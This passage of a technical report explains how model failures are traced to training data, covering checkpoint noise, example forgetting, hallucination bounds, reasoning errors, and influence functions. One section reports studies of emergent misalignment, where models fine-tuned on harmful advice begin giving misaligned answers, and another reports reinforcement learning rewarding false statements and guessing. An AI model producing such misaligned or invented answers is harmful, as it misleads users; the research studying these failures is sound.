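Widely spaced checkpoints also make changes look sudden, because nothing is measured between them. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. To see the name error more closely, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. The dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850, compared with step 2,000 in the official model of the same size. Part of that difference comes from comparing two training runs, so the more precise onset step found in a rerun does not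 apply exactly to the original model.

### Separating real changes from noise

A score can change between checkpoints even when nothing of interest has happened. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that accuracy on a science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points during the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Yes/no questions can be especially unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports dropping some of them from its evaluations because models tended to swing between the more common and less common answer.

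*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of this noise. Parameter instability comes from training, because each batch moves the parameters a little and a checkpoint may be saved when their values are unusual. Evaluation instability comes from the measurement, as when a model samples one answer to a maths problem and happens to get it right. Sampling more answers reduces evaluation instability but can't correct for an unrepresentative checkpoint.

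Wang and colleagues address parameter instability by averaging the parameters of the last few checkpoints and evaluating the resulting model. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, averaging divides its variance by N. They address evaluation instability by using Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They judge the remedies by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 when the order is random. The table gives the average τ over two maths and two coding benchmarks for their largest model.

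| Method | Average τ |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, one answer | 0.652 |
| Average of five checkpoints | 0.733 |
| Pass@16 | 0.722 |
| Both | 0.808 |

They also ranked 12 small models before and after identical fine-tuning. With one answer per question, half of all pairs of models swapped order, as would be expected by chance. With Pass@16, 22.73% of pairs did. But Pass@k did worse on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses several times will often pick the right option. On one Chinese exam, τ fell from 0.910 with the single most likely answer to 0.304 with Pass@4.

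These remedies can make an onset harder to find. Kendall's τ is highest when scores improve steadily, so a real but temporary failure lowers it and looks like instability. Averaging checkpoints can also make the onset harder to date. In some of the experiments, checkpoints were 12.5 billion tokens apart, so averaging four of them combined models from a span of 37.5 billion tokens. A sensible compromise is to confirm that a change is real with averaged checkpoints, then date it with single checkpoints, sampling many answers from each.

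Repeated sampling is also useful for rare failures. If 2% of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, a single response will usually be harmless, but 16 responses have a 28% chance of including at least one harmful one. *K2-V2* shows the risk of relying on single responses. Its developers tested ten checkpoints on the same prompts, and the score for explaining quantum entanglement to three audiences fell from 0.85 to 0.25 between two stages. They attribute the drop to heavy training on mathematics. The later response did repeatedly reconsider its answer in a loop, but one bad response doesn't show how often that happened.

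### Following single training examples

The methods described so far measure the failure itself. A developer can also record how the model's loss on individual training examples changes during training, which may reveal bad data before anyone notices a failure.

Toneva and colleagues developed an early version for classifiers in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018). A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies an example correctly at one step and incorrectly at the next. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Frequent forgetting can indicate a wrong label or an unusual example, because training on the other examples keeps moving the model towards a different answer.

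In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced dataset cartography, which computes two numbers for each training example. Confidence is the average probability the model gives the example's label over several passes through the data, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability across the passes. The invented figures below show typical patterns over four passes.

| Example | Probability of its label | Confidence | Variability |
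|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85, 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rare but correct | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Low confidence with low variability suggests a wrong label. But if training had stopped after two passes, the rare example would have looked much like the mislabelled one, so a person still has to read the examples the method flags. Researchers still use cartography for classification. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), for instance, applies it to label errors in three Russian text collections, the largest with 49,000 training examples.

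Neither method carries over easily to pretraining, where documents have no labels and the model may read most of them only once. Researchers therefore track a document's loss, or its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) measures forgetting as the rise in a document's log-perplexity after the model is fine-tuned on a new task. A table of these measurements shows which tasks made the model forget which documents. Perplexity can miss important forgetting, though, since a model may forget a name and still predict the words around it well. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, question whether perplexity is a good measure of forgetting and propose measures of how well a model retains facts about particular entities.

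Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the loss curves of memorised sequences into the contributions of individual training updates. They found that, for sequences that a model recites, updates from other data caused forgetting, which explains why such sequences need many copies. A false claim can therefore have little effect if it appeared once, early in training, and a large effect if it appeared repeatedly.

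### Which models allow this, and what an onset establishes

Vendors of closed models don't publish intermediate checkpoints, as *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) notes, so nobody outside those companies can separate the effects of their training stages. Three open model families are especially useful for this kind of analysis.

| Model family | Published checkpoints | Use in tracing |
|---|---|---|
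| Pythia | 154 per model, including 10 in the first 512 steps | Finding early onsets in pretraining |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | Many within pretraining, and one or more after each later stage | Comparing stages, then bisecting within them |
| K2-V2 | Training history from pretraining through later stages | Studying a larger model |

All three also publish their training data. To identify which examples might have caused a failure that appears at a given step, a researcher also needs the order in which the data was used in training, which Pythia's developers provide.

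The batches on that list are only candidates. In the "Présent" illustration, the batches before checkpoint 33 changed the answer, but those before checkpoint 10 contributed just as much. A change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could also make a failure appear at a particular time, whatever the data. Researchers can test the listed batches by returning to the last good checkpoint and continuing training with those batches moved later. If the onset of the failure moves with them, the batches are probably responsible.

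The name error that Dahiya and Blondin studied is an example of the other outcome. They examined nine more training runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which differed in random seed, data order or starting parameters. The error appeared early in every run, so no particular batch can be the cause. When a failure appears at a similar point in every run, a developer has to extend the search from the batches near the onset to the whole data mixture and how the model learns from it.

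## What training-dynamics studies show about when failures emerge

When a failure appears at a similar point in every training run, researchers can study it in small models trained on data they wrote themselves, so they know which statements are true and how often each one appears. Larger models trained on ordinary data give more realistic results, but their failures are harder to explain because many things change at once. Most of the evidence on when failures emerge comes from small, controlled experiments.

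### Invented facts arrive with real ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of fictional people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. For each person, the researchers held out five of the 25 phrasings of each attribute for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence it had read.

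The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value is. If there are 100 equally common university majors, a model at this stage gives each a probability of 1%, whoever the biography is about. Then its loss on the attributes stopped improving, often for a long time. Finally, it began to connect people to their own attributes, and its accuracy rose from near zero. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The same three phases appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size, model size and architecture.

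The model was still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues studied attention, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They saved attention patterns from one model at several points in training and imposed them on a second model trained from scratch. Patterns from later in the plateau helped the second model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed its plateau. The model therefore seems to develop a way to look up a person by name during the plateau.

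The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. The best it can do for these people is to use the general frequencies. But once the model started learning about the people in its training data, it also started making confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, but far more confident than it should have been. This overconfidence increases the loss. For example, giving each of 100 majors a probability of 1% produces a loss of 4.6 on the correct major, while putting 90% on a wrong major and spreading the rest evenly produces a loss of 6.9.

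A developer who checked the training batches from around the time these invented attributes first appeared would find accurate biographies. The same training that taught the model about real people led it to make things up about others, so removing those batches would probably delay both the knowledge and the errors.

How long the plateau lasts depends on how evenly the data cover people. When some people appear much more often than others, the model leaves the plateau sooner but learns about the rarer ones more slowly. Models trained on a small group first and then on everyone had learned more by the end than models trained on everyone throughout. So confident errors can start earlier or later even if no false statements are added to the data or removed from it.

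These experiments used controlled data. The three phases held across five random seeds, but most of the other results come from single runs. The main limit is realism, because the model read only biographies, while a commercial model learns thousands of things at once. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that similar plateaus occur in ordinary text.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked the rate of such errors to the share of facts that appear only once in that data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

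The argument concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different obscure person. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about someone who appears only once, is therefore 20%. This rate estimates the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone not in the corpus, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. Intuitively, a source that mentions many people only once probably has many more it hasn't mentioned yet.

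A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies, just as it rains on about 30% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. If 20% of birthday statements in the source concern people missing from the corpus, a model that gave all its probability to the birthdays it had seen would be overconfident. Pretraining discourages overconfidence because a model that could lower its loss by scaling its confident predictions up or down will tend to learn to do so. About 20% of the birthday statements that a calibrated model generates will therefore be ones it has not seen.

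The model has no way to choose the right date for those statements. Of 365 possible birthdays, 364 are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. The full result says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any prompt, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

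The ten-statement corpus is far too small for this formula to give a useful result. With the same singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of 0.02, the minimum error rate depends on corpus size as follows.

| Training statements | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 5.7% |
| 100 million | 16.0% |
| 10 billion | 17.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so the limit is nearly the best possible.

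In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate on a test where half the statements are true and half are random errors. In the birthday example, 20% of the true statements concern people the model has never read about. If it rejects all of them, it gets 10% of the test wrong, which implies that at least about 20% of what it generates will be errors. The proof also covers errors with other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounting to a weakness of the model rather than a gap in its data.

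When a model invents a birthday, there may be no false document in its training data to find. The singleton facts, which appear only once in the data, are correct and don't cause the error, but their number indicates how much is missing from the data.

The argument does not establish when in training the errors begin. Combining it with the biographies shows that the answer depends on what counts as an error. During the plateau, a model asked for a birthday spreads its probability over all the dates, so a date sampled from it is almost always wrong. These sampling errors are present from the start and become less common as the model learns, whereas confident wrong answers about strangers begin when the plateau ends.

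Kalai and colleagues say that only base models have to make these errors. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent an answer, though it would be badly calibrated. They argue that later training often fails to teach this caution because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. If a model still invents an answer after fine-tuning, examining how answers are scored may therefore be more useful than examining the fine-tuning examples.

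### Testing the singleton argument

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate directly. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts each. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase is smaller than the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the minimum in the formula.

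They then fine-tuned four language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer false statements and faster learning. During ordinary training, the models kept getting better at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" while still making many false statements when they wrote freely. A developer who tracked only the answers to prompts would have missed those false statements.

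The timing of repeated examples also mattered. Miao and Kearns trained the smallest T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each, and the model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. The two GPT-2 models got worse with late repetition, but repetition at the start of training reduced their false statements by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns suspect the difference comes from the architectures, but they did not isolate the reason. Since modern chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, the larger improvement in T5 may not carry over to them.

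The bound also assumes that a model cannot tell true unseen statements from false ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this is wrong for science, where known facts make some new claims more plausible than others. They suppose that each plausible new claim has a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of true to false claims among such claims then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If both α and β are one half, a model should produce one discovery for every false claim.

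Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They controlled the singleton rate and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more singletons made more correct discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. So singletons are connected to the invention of both true and false statements, and removing them to reduce errors could also reduce correct discoveries.

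### Two kinds of reasoning error

A model can have learned every fact it needs for multi-step reasoning and still skip a step. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this using networks of points connected by one-way links. The model had to give a route from one point to another. Because the researchers generated the networks, they could check every link in a route.

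In one route-finding task, the prompt listed the links the model was allowed to use. The full network had 10 points, and its various subsets of links gave almost 4 million examples. With 20% of these available for training, the model first learned which links existed in the full network and only later learned to follow the list. In between, it proposed routes that existed in the full network but used links missing from the list, which Dai and colleagues call path reuse. With only 0.1% of the examples, the model never got past this stage, even though its training and validation loss kept falling.

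In a second task, the model had to find routes from memory in networks of 1,000 points, grouped into communities with more links within them than between them. Accuracy rose close to 100% early in training and then declined. It fell from 100% to 98% in a network with 10 communities, but from 97% to 85% in one with 50. The model increasingly jumped ahead to points that should have come several steps later, often skipping the poorly connected points that join two communities. Dai and colleagues call this path compression.

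The proposed explanation is that points on the same route often appear together in the training text. A model trained on many routes from A through B and C to D associates A with D as well as with B. When the association with D grows stronger than the one with B, the model outputs a link from A to D that does not exist. Adding layers to the model did not prevent this.

A similar decline appeared in ordinary language. The researchers turned a network of 500 people into short stories about friends and coworkers and trained new models on these stories. The models gave the most complete chains of relationships early in training. The chains then became shorter and never returned to their early length, although the loss stayed low.

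A skipped step in an answer could come from either kind of error, but comparing checkpoints can distinguish the two. If earlier checkpoints also skip the step, the model may not yet have learned to use the information in its prompt, and more varied examples could help. If earlier checkpoints got it right, further training on the same data may be part of the problem. Supervised fine-tuning also repaired path compression less reliably after longer pretraining.

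The data were fully controlled here too, but the timing of path compression may not transfer to large models. Dai and colleagues measured progress in units of seven passes over the training data. In pretraining, a large model may train on most documents only once, so such a late decline seems more likely for texts that developers repeat, such as a small fine-tuning set.

### New facts in fine-tuning

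In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share that contained facts the model had not learned in pretraining. The model learned these facts much more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. Its tendency to answer other questions wrongly rose linearly as it learned the new facts.

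The harm therefore comes late in fine-tuning. According to Kalai and colleagues, the same study found that invented answers first became less common and then more common. Early in fine-tuning, the model mostly learns to use facts it already has and has not yet absorbed the new ones. Stopping then should avoid much of the harm.

Zucchet and colleagues saw damage much earlier. When they fine-tuned their small model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people it already knew did not cause this collapse, and mixing old biographies with the new ones reduced it. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers suspect that the new facts overwrote old ones in the feed-forward layers, which store most of the network's associations. Gekhman and colleagues mixed new facts with familiar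 ones, which may have protected their model as the old biographies did here.

Overwriting is only one possible explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their fine-tuning data answered unfamiliar examples. If those examples gave confident answers, the model learns to answer confidently whether or not it knows the fact. The paper also cites work by Sun and colleagues, who showed that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Under Kang's explanation, unfamiliar examples in general could be responsible for an error, while Sun's predicts that the wrong answer will be one of the newly learned names.

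### False statements that a model writes and then learns

Reinforcement learning can teach a model false statements that appear in no training document. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole text more probable, including any false statement in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models remember such statements.

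The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. QuALITY contains questions about articles and stories, and the models first received extra pretraining on those texts. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions. The researchers used another model to extract one false statement per question from reasoning that led to a correct answer, and called this collection HalluSet-train. HalluSet-heldout contains false statements that the models wrote about questions they never trained on.

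Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with the statement as one option. They tested recall at the start of training and at eight later checkpoints. A statement's memorisation score is its average recall after the model wrote it minus its recall at the last checkpoint before the model wrote it. For example, if the model did not choose the statement beforehand but chose it at four of the five later checkpoints, the score is 0.8. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

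| Dataset | HalluSet-train | HalluSet-heldout |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 | +0.47 |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 | −0.13 |

The probability of the false statements, given the original questions, also rose sharply from the checkpoint just before the update to the one just after. The models mostly kept what they had learned through a second pass over the data. They also became less cautious after training had rewarded the false statement, choosing "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often when it was the right choice.

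Scores were almost the same whether or not the model had corrected itself. On TriviaQA, statements that a model later withdrew in its reasoning scored within 0.18 points of those it did not withdraw. Training rewards the tokens in both cases, and a later correction leaves the false statement in the text.

False statements about hard questions had higher scores. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from their training method, GRPO, which takes several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.6. If six are correct, each correct attempt gets about 0.6. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct attempt.

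The researchers did not choose the false statements, so the experiment was only partly controlled, but they knew when each one appeared and had a comparison group. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the false statements, because the models trained on the questions in only one of the two groups. Training on a question could make related claims more familiar, whether true or false. A stricter test would repeat the same update with only the false sentence removed. A multiple-choice test can show that a model has become more likely to recognise a claim, but not that it will make the claim unprompted.

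### The onset of emergent misalignment

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied when emergent misalignment appears in models they fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. They trained an adapter, a small addition to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The simplest version can add only a single direction to the model's activations, so researchers can follow that direction from checkpoint to checkpoint.

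The direction turned sharply during a short part of the training run, around when the gradient peaked. The researchers linked this turn to a rapid rise in misaligned answers, which was easiest to see when they multiplied the adapter's effect by a constant. That multiplication matters for tracing because a model may already have learned a harmful direction that is still too weak to change many of its answers.

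In a second 2025 study, *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch measured how much the whole distribution of a model's answers changed between checkpoints. They agree that there is a rapid transition but found that behaviour changed after the gradient peaked. A developer who dates the failure from harmful answers could therefore examine batches that arrived after the important internal change.

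The sharp turn is also weak evidence about which examples were responsible. When every example in the fine-tuning set is bad advice, the batches around the turn look much like those before it, and a different order might have produced a similar turn at a similar step. The researchers controlled what kind of data the models saw, but they observed the timing of the turn without testing the effect of moving particular examples. It is unclear whether the change would be as sharp in ordinary development, where harmful examples are usually a small part of a mixed dataset.

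### What the onset can and cannot explain

The timing of a failure is useful mainly because it suggests where to look next, and different patterns call for different searches.

| Pattern | Example | What the batches near the onset contain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth | Wrong answers after fine-tuning on new facts | A few of many examples that each add a little |
| Late decline | Skipped steps in reasoning | The same correct routes the model has already read many times |
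| Sudden onset, uniform data | Emergent misalignment | Bad examples like those in earlier batches |
| Sudden onset, one statement | A false claim rewarded in reinforcement learning | The claim itself |
| Arrival with a capability | Confident errors about unseen people | Accurate information about other people |

Only the rewarded false claim has an onset that points fairly directly to its source, and Atmakuru and Goyal already knew that source because they were tracking known statements through training. A developer usually has to work backwards from a failure and pick out its source from many other statements in the same training interval.

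A sudden onset can have the same kind of cause as a gradual one, as in the "Présent" illustration. A failure that begins at the same time as a useful ability may still be separable from it. Zucchet and colleagues found that confident errors and knowledge began together in their model, but teaching the same knowledge another way might not produce the errors.

Timing also can't show whether a failure came from a false document or a missing one. An incorrect birthday may become more probable because the training data contained a wrong date, because the model learned the usual form of a birthday statement, or because it learned to answer instead of abstaining. All three could happen in the same stretch of training. The experiments on singleton facts provide better evidence of a cause because they compare models trained on deliberately varied data. A single training run doesn't allow that comparison,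 even if its curve shows exactly when the failure emerged.

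## Estimating influence from the finished model

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate what removing a training example would do. It combines the gradient of the query, the gradient of the loss on the training example, and the curvature of the training loss around the finished parameters.

### Giving one example slightly more weight

Write θ for the full list of the model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

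J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, and calculus works with small ones. The derivation therefore gives one example z a small extra weight ε and follows the best parameters as ε changes. The objective becomes J(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ), and θ*(ε) is the point that minimises it. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so the left side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative is also zero. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

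H (dθ*/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian of J. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j increases. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. With a single parameter, multiplying by H⁻¹ just means dividing by the curvature. A developer cares about the query f rather than the parameters, so the last step applies the chain rule and multiplies by the gradient of f:

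influence of z on f = df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

This is the gradient comparison from the section on queries, with H⁻¹ as the extra factor between the two gradients.

A positive influence means that more weight on z raises f. If f is the log-probability of a wrong answer, examples with positive scores support the error. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N, and f changes by about

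(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The minus sign disappears because removing an example is the opposite of giving it extra weight. Published scores use both conventions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) defines influence by adding an example and keeps the minus sign. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) defines it by removing an example and omits the sign. Using a loss as the query instead of a log-probability also reverses the meaning of a score, so it helps to check both choices before deciding which end of a ranking holds the examples responsible for the failure.

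The inverse Hessian matters because the loss curves much more sharply in some directions of parameter space than in others. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures 100 and 1, and the query and a training example both have the gradient (10, 1). The dot product of the gradients is 100 + 1, so the first parameter supplies nearly the whole score. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 100/100 + 1/1, so the two parameters count equally. When a parameter has high curvature, changing it sharply raises the loss on the rest of the data, so one example can barely move it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the practical effect as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

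### A case small enough to check

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, which it predicts for every input. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The curvature H is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing the 10 should therefore change θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5.

If the query is the loss on a test point at 2, its value is ½(2 − 4)² = 2 and its gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, so the predicted change in the query is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives their mean, 2, which reduces the loss to 0, so the exact change is −2.

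| Quantity | Influence function | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Change in θ when the 10 is removed | −1.5 | −2 |
| New value of θ | 2.5 | 2 |
| Change in the loss at the test point | −3 | −2 |

The estimated change in θ is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of all four points. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct −2. With a million training examples, this error would be negligible for a single removal, but it still matters when a developer removes a large share of the data at once.

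The error in the loss has a different cause. The estimate follows the slope of the query's loss at θ = 4 in a straight line, but the loss flattens out as θ approaches 2. The predicted fall of 3 from a starting value of 2 would make the loss −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The two errors partly cancel here, because the same straight line with the correct move of −2 would have given a fall of 4.

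### Where neural networks break the derivation

The toy model has one minimum, training reaches it, and the curvature there is positive. Neural networks usually have none of these properties.

Neural networks have many equally good solutions. If the loss depends only on the sum of two parameters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The curvature in that direction is zero (the Hessian is singular), so the influence formula divides by zero. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. The loss may curve downwards in some directions there, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of those directions' contribution to the estimate.

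Practitioners make two repairs. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which combines how much each parameter changes the network's outputs with how much those changes affect the loss, and ignores the way the outputs themselves bend as parameters move. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature. They then add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that nothing divides by zero. The working formula is

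influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θˢ)

Here I is the identity matrix and θˢ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped.

The repairs make the formula computable, but they don't make its estimates match the results of retraining. In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of deleting an example and retraining, and called the estimates "fragile". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the formula's original form as performing poorly in practice.

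### The question the estimate answers instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence-function estimates and retraining results into five parts.

| Source of disagreement | What differs |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins from the original random parameters, the estimate from the finished ones |
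| Proximity | Damping holds the parameters near their current values |
| Non-convergence | Further training improves the model on all its data, whatever is removed |
| Linearisation | The estimate follows a straight line where the true response curves |
| Solver | The software only approximates the inverse matrix |

For each model, they deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured how far apart the resulting networks' outputs were. Across tasks from regression to a small language model, the factors in the top three rows of the table accounted for most of the disagreement. In the language model, non-convergence contributed the most.

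The toy model shows why non-convergence is arguably not an error. Suppose training had stopped at θ = 5. Deleting the 10 and training to the minimum gives 2, a fall of 3. But θ would have fallen by 1 anyway, from 5 to 4, if training had continued with nothing removed, so that part of the fall is not an effect of deleting the 10.

Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target, the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the finished model and adjusts the parameters to do worse on one example, as if unlearning it, while keeping the predictions on the training data close to what they were and the parameters close to their old values. In symbols, it is the θ that minimises

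(1/N) Σ D(new output on zᵢ, old output on zᵢ) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output has moved from the old one. It is zero when the two agree, and for common losses, minimizing it amounts to training on the model's old predictions instead of the original labels. The last term is the damping, a penalty on the squared distance from the old parameters. Because the finished model already agrees with its own predictions, it is a minimum of this objective when ε is 0, however early training stopped. In the toy model stopped at 5, removing the 10 with no damping gives a response of 3.33, and the influence function estimates 3.75.

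The following table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three ways of measuring the effect of a removal, for networks that classify handwritten digits. A value of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
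| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures for retraining are imprecise because each network had only 20 removals, but none is high. Those in the right-hand column are higher, but they slightly overstate how well the method works for tracing, which depends on how the examples are ranked. The rank agreement for LeNet was only 0.52.

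How reassuring this is depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled or influential examples doesn't require exact agreement with retraining, and that seems right for identifying candidate examples to investigate. It is less reassuring for a developer who wants to know whether the failure would have developed at all. The proximal Bregman response holds the rest of the model's behaviour in place, so it can't represent an example's role in helping to set off a reorganisation of the network early in training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method, and they checked its accuracy only against that response.

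### Making the curvature affordable

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion entries. No computer can store that, let alone invert it.

The solution that takes the least computation is to leave out the curvature and multiply the two gradients directly, which assumes the curvature is the same in every direction. This works poorly in large language models. When Grosse and colleagues tried it on a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-ranked texts had no noticeable relationship to the query.

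An older approach, used by LiSSA, estimates the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient through repeated small corrections, without constructing the matrix. Each correction requires at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer can take thousands of corrections, and the process must be repeated for each query.

EK-FAC instead builds a compressed version of the curvature once and reuses it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is the product of two numbers, the activation coming into the weight and the gradient coming back from the layer's output. The K-FAC approximation assumes that these activations and returning gradients are independent, which splits the block into two matrices with a million entries each, one for the inputs and one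 for the outputs. It also ignores interactions between layers.

The independence assumption is false, and EK-FAC corrects part of the resulting error. The two tables determine a set of directions in parameter space and a curvature for each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient along that direction. The gradients come from text that the model fills in by sampling from its own predictions. Inverting the result only requires dividing by the measured curvature plus λ in each direction. For the example layer, EK-FAC stores three million numbers, three times as many as the layer has weights.

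In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA did and took far less time over ten queries. More data doesn't eliminate its errors, though, because they come from the assumed structure. Grosse and colleagues also applied it only to the feed-forward layers and treated the attention layers as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested the effect of leaving attention out on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. The accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, though the drop may or may not be similar in a model thousands of times larger.

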